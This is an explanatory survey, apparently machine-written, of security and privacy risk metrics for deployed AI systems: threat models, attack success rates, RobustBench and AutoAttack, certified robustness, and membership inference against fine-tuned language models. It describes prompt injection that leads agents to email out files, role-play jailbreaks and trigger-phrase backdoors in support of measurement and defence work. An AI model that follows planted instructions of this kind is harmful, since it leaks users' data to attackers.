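# Security and privacy risk metrics for deployed AI systems

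## What a risk metric for a deployed AI system measures

A security or privacy risk metric for an AI system is a number that describes how easily someone can make the system misbehave or give up information, or how much harm follows. Developers publish such numbers when they release a model, companies compare them before buying a product, and EU law requires the makers of the most capable models to test for attacks. The metrics include percentages of attacks that worked, severity scores, mathematical limits on leakage, and sums of money. People often call all of these "risk", although they measure quite different things.

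### The system and the model inside it

A model is a trained mathematical function that takes in text or an image and produces a prediction or more text. People rarely use a model alone. A deployed system is the model together with the filters, tools, data access and permissions with which people use it. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, treat the model as one software component among sensors, data stores and other programs. One of their examples is LangChain, a framework for connecting language models to other software. Its arithmetic component passed text written by the model to the Python command that executes code, so anyone who could steer what the model wrote could run a program on the machine. Testing the model alone would not have uncovered this flaw, because it was in how LangChain handled the model's output.

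In prompt injection, an attacker slips instructions into the text that a model reads. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares its effect on a plain chatbot with its effect on an agent, a language model that plans over several steps and uses tools such as a browser or an email account. The attack makes the chatbot produce misleading text, but it may make the agent leak private data or run code. The paper concludes that trustworthiness has to be judged at the level of the system.

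Researchers nonetheless often test models, which are easier to obtain than finished products and easier to retest under the same conditions. A rate measured on a model can be higher or lower than the product's rate. A filter may stop an attack that would succeed against the model alone, and a tool may open a route for attack that the test didn't include.

### Threat models

A claim that a system is secure means little without a threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows, can access, and can spend in time and money. For example, a shop whose AI agent answers customers' emails might assume an attacker who wants customer records, knows nothing about the AI model, can send emails to the public address, and will spend a week and a hundred dollars.

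*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) gives these elements a standard vocabulary. It is the attack taxonomy of NIST, the US standards agency, which plans to update it every year. The taxonomy lists what an attacker may control: some of the training data, the labels on that data, the model's parameters, its source code, or the inputs it receives in use. Many attackers can only send queries and read the answers. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds control over resources that the system will later read, such as a web page or document.

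Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and works through the ordinary interface. Gray-box attacks lie in between. Few outsiders have white-box knowledge of a commercial product, but researchers assume it in order to test the worst case. The black-box attacker is more realistic and not always much weaker. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box attacks can fool a classifier, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. The threat model should therefore include the attacker's budget, since a limit of 50 queries per account could considerably hinder such an attacker unless new accounts are free.

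### Attacks and the properties they violate

Security specialists traditionally sort breaches by the property the attacker violates. A system has integrity if it does what it should, confidentiality if its secrets stay secret, and availability if it works when people need it. Vassilev and colleagues keep this division but put confidentiality under the heading "privacy" and add a category for misuse.

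**Evasion** violates integrity. The attacker alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. ID.me, a company that verifies identities by face recognition for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or held up pictures of someone else. US prosecutors later said a New Jersey man wore various wigs to get fake driver's licences verified, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Academic work on evasion has concentrated on tiny, mathematically optimised changes to pixels. Real attackers seem to use simpler methods. In a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, they had cropped, masked or blurred images.

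**Poisoning** means corrupting training data or stored data so that a model later misbehaves. It can violate integrity, as when attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail in the hope of shifting its spam filter so that later malicious mail would pass. It can also violate availability. Researchers have shown that spam filled with words from ordinary correspondence can train a filter to block legitimate mail until the filter is useless.

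**Privacy attacks** violate confidentiality. In membership inference, the attacker determines whether a given record was in a model's training data. If the model was trained on records of patients with a rare disease, learning that a neighbour's record was in the data reveals the neighbour's diagnosis. Other privacy attacks recover the training data itself or copy the model.

**Prompt injection** can violate any of the three properties. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, and Vassilev and colleagues compare this weakness to the one behind decades of attacks on databases. In the indirect form, the attacker places instructions in content that the system reads. For example, an attacker might send an email instructing an assistant to forward the user's inbox to a stranger (confidentiality), summarise a contract wrongly (integrity), or work through an endless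 task before answering (availability).

**Misuse** fits none of the three well. The typical case is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. For example, a user might tell a chatbot to play a character who has no rules and get an answer the developer meant to block. The service stays up and no records leak, and any harm may fall on a third party who has never used the system.

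**Supply chain attacks** are defined by their route into a system and can compromise any of the properties. Smith and Ingram report that in late 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models. The standard installer installed the malicious package instead of the real one, and the package then collected usernames and files from developers' machines. Under NIST's definitions, this was ordinary cybercrime against AI developers. A supplier's model that behaves well until it receives a secret trigger phrase is an attack on machine learning itself. This kind of attack is harder to find because nobody can read a model's parameters as they would read source code.

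### Susceptibility, exposure, severity and loss

The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025), a standard for estimating losses from cyber incidents, defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". It divides the frequency into how often someone acts against the system and how probable it is that the action does harm. If we also separate what an attack does from what it costs, we get four quantities.

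*Susceptibility* is how often an attack works when someone tries it. *Exposure* is how often someone tries. *Severity* is what a success does, for example whether it alters a sentence or empties a database. *Loss* is the cost of that effect to a particular organisation. Severity and loss come apart because the same leak of 10,000 names costs a hospital far more than a hobby shop. Scores such as CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System for software flaws, and its extension to AI agents, AIVSS, concern severity. For money, the relation is:

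expected loss per year = attempts per year × share that succeed × average cost of a success

Suppose the shop installs its email agent twice, with the same model and instructions. Agent A serves a mailbox for registered trade customers and can see only the order the sender asks about. Agent B serves the public mailbox, can search all customer records, and can attach files to its replies. In a test, 4 of every 100 emails with planted instructions succeed against each agent. All the figures are invented.

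| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility (attack success rate) | 4% | 4% |
| Exposure (attempts per year) | 50 | 1,000 |
| Successful attacks per year | 2 | 40 |
| Severity | A false or absurd reply | Customer records leave the company |
| Average cost of a success | $100 | $15,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $200 | $600,000 |

The attack success rates are identical, but the expected losses differ by a factor of 3,000. The shop could spend months halving the attack success rate for agent B and save $300,000 a year. It could instead remove the agent's access to the full database, which would eliminate most of the loss but might not change the measured success rate.

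The factors depend on each other. In the FAIR standard, the probability that an attacker acts depends on the value the attacker expects, the effort required, and the risk of getting caught. Agent B draws more attempts partly because it guards something worth stealing, and a defence that makes attacks laborious should reduce the number of attempts as well as the share that succeed. The formula describes a given year adequately, but it is less reliable for forecasting the effects of a change. An average is also a poor guide to rare disasters, so the FAIR Institute allows analysts to state a probability instead, such as a 50% chance of losing more than $100,000 within twelve months.

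Real tests also show that an attack's success rate does not indicate how much harm it would do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, attacked simulated agents running on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports an average success rate of 57% over five malicious tasks. These ranged in severity from sending an innocuous email to a stranger to emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom note. The file theft had a low success rate but would do more harm than the innocuous email. The average also does not show that one of the serious attacks, getting the agent to download and run a malicious script, frequently succeeded.

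### Rates of success and error

The attack success rate (ASR) is the usual measure of susceptibility:

ASR = attacks judged successful ÷ attacks attempted

Published attack success rates are hard to compare because testers judge and count successes differently. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule (such as whether the agent sent the file) or another model, and a lenient judge produces a higher rate. Some testers divide by the number of attempts, while others divide by the number of attack goals and record a goal as achieved if any attempt succeeds. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model, but the models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded.

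ASR at k attempts is the share of goals that an attacker achieves at least once in k tries. Language models are partly random, so the same attack may fail once and work the next time. When CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every try had been independent with a 57% chance of success, the rate would have reached practically 100%. The actual rate was lower, presumably because attacks almost always fail on some tasks and succeed quickly on others. An attacker who can retry freely is therefore a greater risk than the single-attempt rate suggests, but treating the attempts as independent would overstate that risk.

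Other measures concern tests that sort cases into two groups, such as records that were or were not in the training data, or emails with and without planted instructions. Two rates describe such a test:

true positive rate (TPR) = real cases flagged ÷ all real cases

false positive rate (FPR) = non-cases flagged ÷ all non-cases

Neither TPR nor FPR means much alone, since a test that flags everything has a perfect TPR. Suppose the shop screens 10,000 emails a month, of which 10 contain planted instructions, with a detector whose TPR is 90% and whose FPR is 1%. It catches 9 of the 10 but also flags about 100 innocent emails, so roughly eleven of every twelve alarms are false. The shop wants its detector to have a high TPR, but in membership inference the attacker runs the test, and a high TPR at a low FPR means that the model leaks information about its training data.

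### Measured rates and proved bounds

All the rates so far come from trying attacks and counting successes, so they depend on which attacks the testers tried. In a simulated office, the best attack already known succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some tasks and testing them on others. The best of these succeeded in 81% of cases, though the model had not changed. A measured rate is best read as evidence that an attacker can do at least this well under the test's conditions, and a low rate may only mean that no skilled attacker has tried.

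More testing of the same kind does not remove the problem. If 300 attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%, but only for attacks drawn from the same source as those 300, which excludes attacks based on a new idea.

A proved bound is a mathematical guarantee that no attack within stated assumptions can do better than a certain figure, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Differential privacy is the main example. It adds calibrated randomness to a computation, so that one person's record can change the probability of any result only within a limit set by a parameter, epsilon. In the simplest version of the definition the limit is a factor of e^ε, and for membership inference this implies:

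TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR

With an epsilon of 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-members can correctly flag at most 1.1% of members, which is barely better than guessing. The guarantee weakens quickly as epsilon grows. Vassilev and colleagues note that practitioners often choose large values to keep their results accurate, and that the 2020 US census used 19.61. That value gives a factor of over 300 million, which rules out no amount of leakage. Actual leakage may be far smaller, but the proof does not show it. Vassilev and colleagues therefore also recommend auditing, which means attacking the system to find out how much leaks in practice. The attack gives a lower limit on the leakage, and the proof gives an upper limit.

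Bounds are also valid only under their assumptions. Randomized smoothing can prove, for some images, that no alteration below a certain size will change a classifier's answer. That proof does not cover a man putting on a wig, because the wig changes the image by more than that size. Differential privacy protects training records but gives no guarantee against someone copying the model.

On jailbreaks, Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. They still think testing is worthwhile because it can block enough attacks that finding a working one takes more effort than most attackers will make. A success rate alone does not measure that effort.

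### Privacy, cybersecurity, robustness and trust

Privacy, cybersecurity and robustness overlap a good deal. Privacy concerns the information that leaks out. Cybersecurity covers the whole installation, including servers and passwords that have nothing to do with machine learning. Robustness is how well the system keeps working when someone interferes with its inputs or data. If an email gets an AI agent to send out customer records, the system has failed on all three. A tester can examine all three on the system itself. They can also conflict with other aims. For example, training a classifier to resist altered images usually lowers its accuracy on normal ones.

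Trust differs because it also concerns the people who rely on the system, who may trust it more or less than it deserves. Vassilev and colleagues mention research suggesting that programmers who rely too heavily on AI coding assistants may write less secure code. Qi and colleagues warn that an agent's explanations can increase misplaced trust if they do not reflect how it reached its decision. To measure trust, researchers have to question users or observe their behavior. The level of trust also affects losses. An employee who reads agent B's replies before they go out will stop some of the 40 successful attacks a year, but will probably stop fewer after coming to trust the agent.

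## RobustBench and the robustness of image classifiers

Robust accuracy is the usual measure of how well an image classifier resists evasion. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set up RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by robust accuracy, because it was often unclear which defences worked, even after more than 3,000 papers on the subject. Several defences near the bottom of the leaderboard once had respectable published scores, which came from tests with weak attacks.

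### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that looks normal but that the model gets wrong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines it as an altered image that is a small distance from the original and that the model labels incorrectly. To turn this definition into a test, researchers have to choose a way of measuring distance and a maximum distance.

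RobustBench's largest ranking uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats, birds and airplanes. A digital image stores each pixel as three colour values between 0 and 255. The limit in this ranking is 8/255, so the attacker may raise or lower every colour value by up to 8. People can rarely see the difference. This limit applies to the ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") distance, which is the largest change to any single value. The main alternative, ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change a few values a lot or many values a little.

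Robust accuracy is then:

robust accuracy = test images the model gets right under every alteration within the limit ÷ all test images

Testers can't check every alteration, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values and each can take up to 17 settings within the limit. Instead, they search for an alteration that makes the model give a wrong answer, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD). They calculate the gradient, which shows how to change each colour value to increase the model's error. They then take a small step in that direction, move any value that has passed the limit back to it, and repeat the process perhaps 100 times. If the model gives a wrong answer at any point, it fails on that image.

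A published robust accuracy is a model's accuracy under the worst alterations the testers found. The true figure can be lower but not higher, so a poor search makes a model look more robust than it is.

### Defences that hid the gradient

In 2018, ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, accepted nine papers on defences that were meant to withstand a white-box attacker but had no proof of robustness. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of these defences worked by making the gradient unusable for attacks. Some passed the image through a cleaning step that has no gradient. Others added randomness, or chained together so many calculations that the gradient vanished or exploded. The adversarial examples still existed, but PGD could no longer find them.

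Each trick had a workaround. A cleaning step returns nearly the same image that went in, so the attacker can run it normally and calculate the gradient as if the step did nothing. The attacker gets around randomness by averaging the gradient over many runs. Athalye and colleagues used methods like these to break six of the seven defences completely and the other partially, within the limits the original papers had set. Four of the defences, tested on their own, had 0% accuracy under attack.

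The two papers whose defenses did not hide the gradient used adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to classify them correctly. One of these models still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a test has gone wrong. An attack that takes one step should not beat an attack that takes many, and an attacker who sees only the model's answers should not beat one who sees the whole model. With no limit on changes to the image, every attack should succeed, because the attacker can swap in a different picture. These checks take little effort, and a failed check usually means the attack's search is stuck.

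### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to keep the result from depending on the tester's skill. Their suite, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with settings fixed in advance. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third searches for the smallest alteration that changes the model's answer. The fourth makes random changes and checks the model's output scores, so hiding the gradient doesn't stop it. The model fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

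One of the PGD versions deals with overconfident models. When a model is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of the usual error measure is so small that a computer rounds it to zero. A developer could therefore stop PGD from working by multiplying all of a model's raw scores by a large constant, which changes none of its answers. In this version, Croce and Hein replaced the error measure with one that such scaling doesn't affect.

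AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49 models tested that did not use randomness. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. One model had a published robust accuracy of 66.9%. Two of AutoAttack's four attacks gave similar figures, 69.6% and 66.8%, but the other two gave 29.7% and 29.1%. The combined result was 26.9%, lower than for any single attack, because the attacks succeeded on partly different images.

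AutoAttack is itself a fixed test, and a defence can resist it without being robust. Croce and colleagues therefore generally accept only models that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and do not run an optimisation loop for each answer. They also publish a lower figure whenever someone finds a better attack. The paper on the k-winners-take-all defence reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and a longer search reduced it to 7.4%. More recently, MeanSparse led the CIFAR-10 ranking with 75.3% under AutoAttack, until a version of the 2018 gradient workaround reduced its score to 73.1% and moved it to second place. CAISI's tailored attacks on agents showed that defences for language models can also resist a fixed test without being robust.

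### The current figures

The best RobustBench models, all from 2023 or 2024, score as follows:

| Images | Limit per colour value | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 73.7% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 42.7% | 75.2% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 59.7% | 78.6% |

Models without a defence have a robust accuracy of 0% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although they classify 94.8% and 76.5% of unaltered images correctly. The best-known early defence, from 2018, scored 44.0% on CIFAR-10. There has been real progress since then, much of it from scale. The leading CIFAR-10 model, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), used 300 million additional synthetic images in training.

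The leaderboard is incomplete. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack for a model with a billion parameters and a billion training images, well above the best listed model. Small differences in rank are also unreliable because RobustBench tests ImageNet models on 5,000 images, which gives each score a margin of error of about 1.4 points. The top five models are within 1.2 points of each other. Some entries are also closely related. According to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models in February 2025 included two models, their two smaller versions and three more that researchers had built from them.

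Robust models are also less accurate on normal images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 RobustBench models with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, the robust models were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same design. On CIFAR-100, the gap was 17.5 points, though most of those comparisons used similar rather than identical designs.

Whether that price is worth paying depends on exposure. The ImageNet models in Bunzel's study have an average robust accuracy of 46.7%, against roughly zero for an ordinary model. If every error costs the same and a share p of all images comes from attackers, the robust model is better when:

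p × 46.7 > (1 − p) × 8.5

That is true only if p is above about 15%, and few services receive anywhere near that many attacks. But if an error under attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to about 0.2%. A photo-sorting app would probably do better with the ordinary model, while a system that checks identity documents might not.

### Certified robustness by randomized smoothing

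AutoAttack can show that a model is weak, but it can't prove that a model is strong. Randomized smoothing provides a proof, one image at a time. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe a version that works with any classifier:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each. The noise follows a bell curve, and its spread, sigma, is the same for every colour value (on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1).
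2. Run the classifier on every copy and take a vote. The class with the most votes is the answer.
3. Calculate a lower bound on the probability that the winning class wins on a random noisy copy. If it wins on 925 of 1,000 copies, for example, we can be 99% confident that the true probability is at least 0.9.
4. Convert the bound into a radius:

radius = sigma × Φ⁻¹(bound)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For 0.9 it gives 1.28, so with a sigma of 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. No alteration with an ℓ2 norm below 0.64 can change the result of the vote.

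The reason is that altering the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps with the old one. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most votes from such a shift. Even for that classifier, the winning class keeps a probability of at least Φ(1.28 − d/0.5) after an alteration of size d. This bound is about 75% at d = 0.3 and falls to 50% at d = 0.64, where another class could take over. The formula doesn't depend on the classifier's internal workings, so the method can be used with very large networks.

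Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the voting classifier gets right with a radius of at least a given size. Cohen and colleagues obtained these results on ImageNet, choosing the best sigma for each radius:

| Radius (ℓ2) | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

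More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise. The method is also slow because each answer takes many runs of the classifier. Some later designs avoid the sampling by limiting how much a network's output can change for a given change in its input. *LipShiFT* (2025) does this for a vision transformer, a newer type of image model, but doesn't yet match the best certified models.

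The radii are small compared with the largest change RobustBench allows. A radius of 0.64 covers a change of 163 in one colour value, or of 16 in each of a hundred. A standard ImageNet input has about 150,000 colour values, and changing each by 4, the RobustBench limit, makes a change of size 6.1. The certified 49% and the leaderboard's 59.7% therefore apply to different attackers, and neither can be used to check the other.

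A proof and an attack that use the same perturbation limit can together narrow a model's true robust accuracy to a small range. One RobustBench model from 2020 has a proved robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, so the true figure must be between the two. But the model classifies only 44.7% of unaltered images correctly, so almost nobody would want to use it.

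### Natural corruption and changed data

Fog, blur and camera noise also cause errors, but nobody chooses them to make the model fail, so robustness to them is better measured by average accuracy over likely conditions than by worst-case accuracy. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C apply simulated corruptions to the standard test images at several levels of severity, and a model's score is its average accuracy over all corruptions and levels.

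Resistance to attacks doesn't guarantee a good score on corrupted images. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy simulated fog, an ordinary model got 74.4% right, while three adversarially trained models got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help, however, when results are averaged over all the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. The model's design also matters. In *RobustART* (2021), which trained many designs in the same way, vision transformers took the top five places under AutoAttack, but an older type of network came first on ImageNet-C.

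Data can also change in ways that nobody has simulated, which researchers call distribution shift. Suppose a classifier reads scans correctly 94% of the time at the hospital where its developers trained it and 85% of the time at another hospital with different scanners. The measure is the difference of 9 percentage points. To calculate it, someone has to collect and label images from the second hospital, and the result may not apply to a third.

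### Small pixel changes and real attackers

Real attackers seem to prefer wigs, crops and blurring to optimised changes of 8/255, so robust accuracy may measure a threat that hardly exists. Researchers have known about this gap for years. In slides for their 2018 paper, Athalye and colleagues gave two definitions of an adversarial example. They called the first, any input crafted to fool a neural network, correct but hard to formalise. They called the second, a misclassified input within a small distance of the original, incomplete but easy to formalise.

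Defenders of the narrow definition can reply that it sets a clear minimum standard. Someone who can upload any image file can upload one with changes of 8/255, so a model that fails this test is not secure against that person. This is a good reason to take low scores seriously when attackers can submit files. The argument is weaker for a face-recognition camera, because a man in a wig can't set individual colour values, and a model with 0% robust accuracy might still recognise him.

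High scores are harder to interpret, because cropping or masking an image changes it far more than the limit allows. Some evidence suggests that robustness carries over to other kinds of small change. The billion-parameter model in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* was trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, yet it beat earlier ℓ∞-trained models by about 14 points under ℓ2 attacks. But *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing tool, attacked ten RobustBench models under three measures of distance and exposed worst-case failures that a test with one measure misses. These results are little help in judging larger changes, such as a wig. RobustBench lists six uses for research on small changes, and only one is security. The others include helping models adapt to new tasks and making them easier to interpret.

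Robust accuracy seems most useful for comparing defences and exposing those that don't work. A company that wants to know whether people can fool its identity check should test it with masks, printed photographs and edited files.

### Auditing a robustness claim

In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) distinguish a test, which records how a system behaves under certain conditions, from an audit, which assesses whether the evidence is good enough to support a company's stated claim. The claim must specify the system, its expected behaviour, the conditions and the pass mark.

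The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench classifies 73.7% of test images correctly under AutoAttack when an attacker with full knowledge of the model may change each colour value by up to 8/255. A stronger attack might lower that figure. The leaderboard ranks models but sets no pass mark, and it evaluates only the model. An auditor of a finished product would also need to know what the camera, filters and human reviewers do, and would have to repeat the assessment whenever the model or the incoming images changed.

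Auto-ART automates part of this work. Before accepting a score, it checks for signs of hidden gradients. One of these checks, for a gap of more than 0.15 between the results of white-box and black-box attacks, is based on one of the 2018 warning signs.

Owotogbe and colleagues tried to establish what any robustness audit should cover. They drew 43 requirements from 74 studies, asked 128 practitioners to rate them, and added a 44th, on outside components and suppliers, based on the practitioners' comments. About 81% of the ratings were favourable, but nobody has yet tested whether audits that follow the list catch more failures. This matters in practice because EU law now requires high-risk AI systems to be robust.

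## Membership inference tests and the differential privacy of VaultGemma

A model's replies to ordinary queries can reveal information about its training data. Testers usually measure this leakage by how often membership inference succeeds, and differential privacy limits how often it can succeed. Membership inference attacks and differential privacy proofs both concern the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR), so a tester can check a proof against an attack. For image classifiers, attacks and proofs are hard to compare because they often assume different attackers.

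Several attacks from 2026 work well on language models that have no proof of differential privacy. Google's VaultGemma, which has such a proof, was the largest open language model trained from start to finish with differential privacy when it was released in September 2025.

### Scores and thresholds

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes membership inference as a game. A challenger trains a model on a random sample of records, then flips a coin to choose whether to give the attacker a record from the training data or a fresh record of the same kind. The attacker queries the model and then has to say whether the record was in the training data.

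The attacker calculates a score for the record and labels it a member if the score is above a threshold. With a higher threshold, the attacker mislabels fewer non-members but also finds fewer members, so a single attack has a pair of true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) for each threshold.

The simplest score uses the model's loss, a measure of how wrong the model is about a record. Training reduces the loss on the training data, so a low loss suggests that the record is a member. But the loss also depends on how easy the record is. Any decent classifier has a low loss on a clear photo of an airplane, even one it wasn't trained on, and it may have a high loss on a strange photo that was in its training data.

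Carlini and colleagues' likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, deals with this by judging each record against its own history:

1. The attacker trains many "shadow models" of the same design on random samples of similar data, so that half of them have seen the record and half have not. Most of the experiments used 256.
2. The attacker notes how confident each shadow model is in the record's correct label, and fits one bell curve to the models that saw the record and another to those that didn't.
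3. The attacker queries the real model and calculates:

score = likelihood of its confidence if the record was a member ÷ likelihood if it was not

A score of 10 means that the observed confidence is ten times as likely from a model trained on the record as from one trained without it. An easy photo no longer causes a false alarm, because both curves lie in the same place, so the score is close to 1. The test takes a lot of computation. Each of the small image classifiers took about six minutes to train, so training 256 of them takes roughly a day, and a large language model would require vastly more computation.

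### Why accuracy and AUC mislead

Most earlier papers reported an attack's accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the flaw in this metric with two hypothetical attacks. One determines membership with certainty for a known 0.1% of users and guesses for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for any user. Both are 50.05% accurate overall, but the first exposes one user in a thousand and the second is practically useless.

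The loss attack has a similar problem in practice. It was 60% accurate on a CIFAR-10 classifier, but only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attacker should be most certain, were members. The attack was good at recognising non-members, since the images with the highest loss were all outside the training data. At an FPR of 0.1%, its TPR was 0%.

Another common summary is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR. It equals the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC gives equal weight to every FPR, including those above 50%, where the attack wrongly labels most non-members as members.

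Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a low FPR, such as 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, LiRA is only modestly more accurate than the loss attack (63.8% against 59.4%), but its TPR at 0.1% FPR is 8.4%, against 0.0% for the loss attack. An attacker who can identify 8% of the members with few mistakes has done real damage, even if the rest are safe.

The rate also depends heavily on how the developers trained the model. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers in three ways:

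| Training | Accuracy on new images | LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| The usual recipe in LiRA studies | 93.6% | 10.3% |
| With stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% |
| The same, starting from a pretrained model | 97.0% | 0.5% |

Overfitting means learning the training examples too closely. With the usual training recipe, the average loss on new images was 71 times the loss on training images, which makes the training images easy to recognise. Better training improved both accuracy and privacy in this case, so a high TPR against a carelessly trained model is little evidence of the risk in a well-trained product.

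Jebreel and colleagues also question how researchers set the threshold. Most use the real model's scores on records whose membership they already know, which an outside attacker can't do. When Jebreel and colleagues set the threshold from shadow models alone and aimed for an FPR of 0.001%, the actual FPR for the better-trained classifiers averaged 0.033% and varied widely from model to model. A published TPR at a very low FPR is therefore a better estimate of what an auditor with inside knowledge could achieve than of what an outside attacker could.

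### Fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller collection of text, such as a company's emails. Developers usually train the model on the whole collection several times, so each text leaves a stronger trace than it would in the original training.

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, present an attack called EZ-MIA that needs no shadow models. The attacker runs the text through both the fine-tuned model and the public model from which the developer started. At each token (a word or piece of a word), both models give a probability for the token that actually comes next. The attacker keeps only the positions where the fine-tuned model's top guess is wrong, and calculates:

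score = total rise in log-probability ÷ total fall in log-probability

If fine-tuning raised the log-probabilities of the correct tokens by a total of 30 at some positions and lowered them by a total of 10 at others, the score is 3. The wrong guesses matter because a model has little left to learn from a token it already predicts correctly. Where the model is wrong, training on the text noticeably raises the correct token's probability, though often not enough to make it the top guess.

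The main experiment used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, fine-tuned on 10,000 passages of WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles. Ilić and colleagues then tried to tell these passages from 10,000 others in the same collection:

| | Best earlier attack | EZ-MIA |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.899 | 0.984 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 17.5% | 66.3% |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 1.8% | 14.0% |

The earlier attack already had a good AUC, and EZ-MIA's is somewhat better, but EZ-MIA finds eight times as many members at 0.1% FPR. An attack can also have a high AUC and still find few members at a low FPR. EZ-MIA had an AUC of 0.886 on an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on emails from the energy company Enron, but it found only 3.3% of members at 1% FPR, where guessing would find 1%.

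The figures at 0.1% FPR are uncertain because 0.1% of 10,000 non-members is only ten passages, so the true FPR could easily be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Their attack slides short windows along the text, compares the two models within each window, and counts the windows that suggest membership. Across eleven datasets, its TPR at 1% FPR averaged 14.6%, compared with 5.2% for the strongest earlier attack. Averaging over a whole text hides the traces of membership because a few tokens dominate the average. Technical terms, for instance, become much easier to predict after fine-tuning in members and non-members alike.

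How much a model leaks depends heavily on how the developer fine-tunes it. LoRA, a method that needs fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning, keeps the model's original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. On a collection of news articles, LoRA reduced EZ-MIA's TPR at 1% FPR from 82.6% to 1.5% for GPT-2, and from 99.0% to 17.6% for the much larger Llama-2. Ilić and colleagues tried only one LoRA configuration, so other settings may leak more. Models also leak less about each text when they are fine-tuned on more texts. In a separate test with LoRA, the AUC fell from 0.870 with 10,000 training texts to 0.724 with 250,000.

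Both attacks need the probability of every token. Attackers can get these probabilities if the fine-tuned model is public, and Chen and colleagues point out that vLLM, a common program for running language models, can also return them. A company can block both attacks by letting outsiders see only the finished text.

### Commercial models and misleading benchmarks

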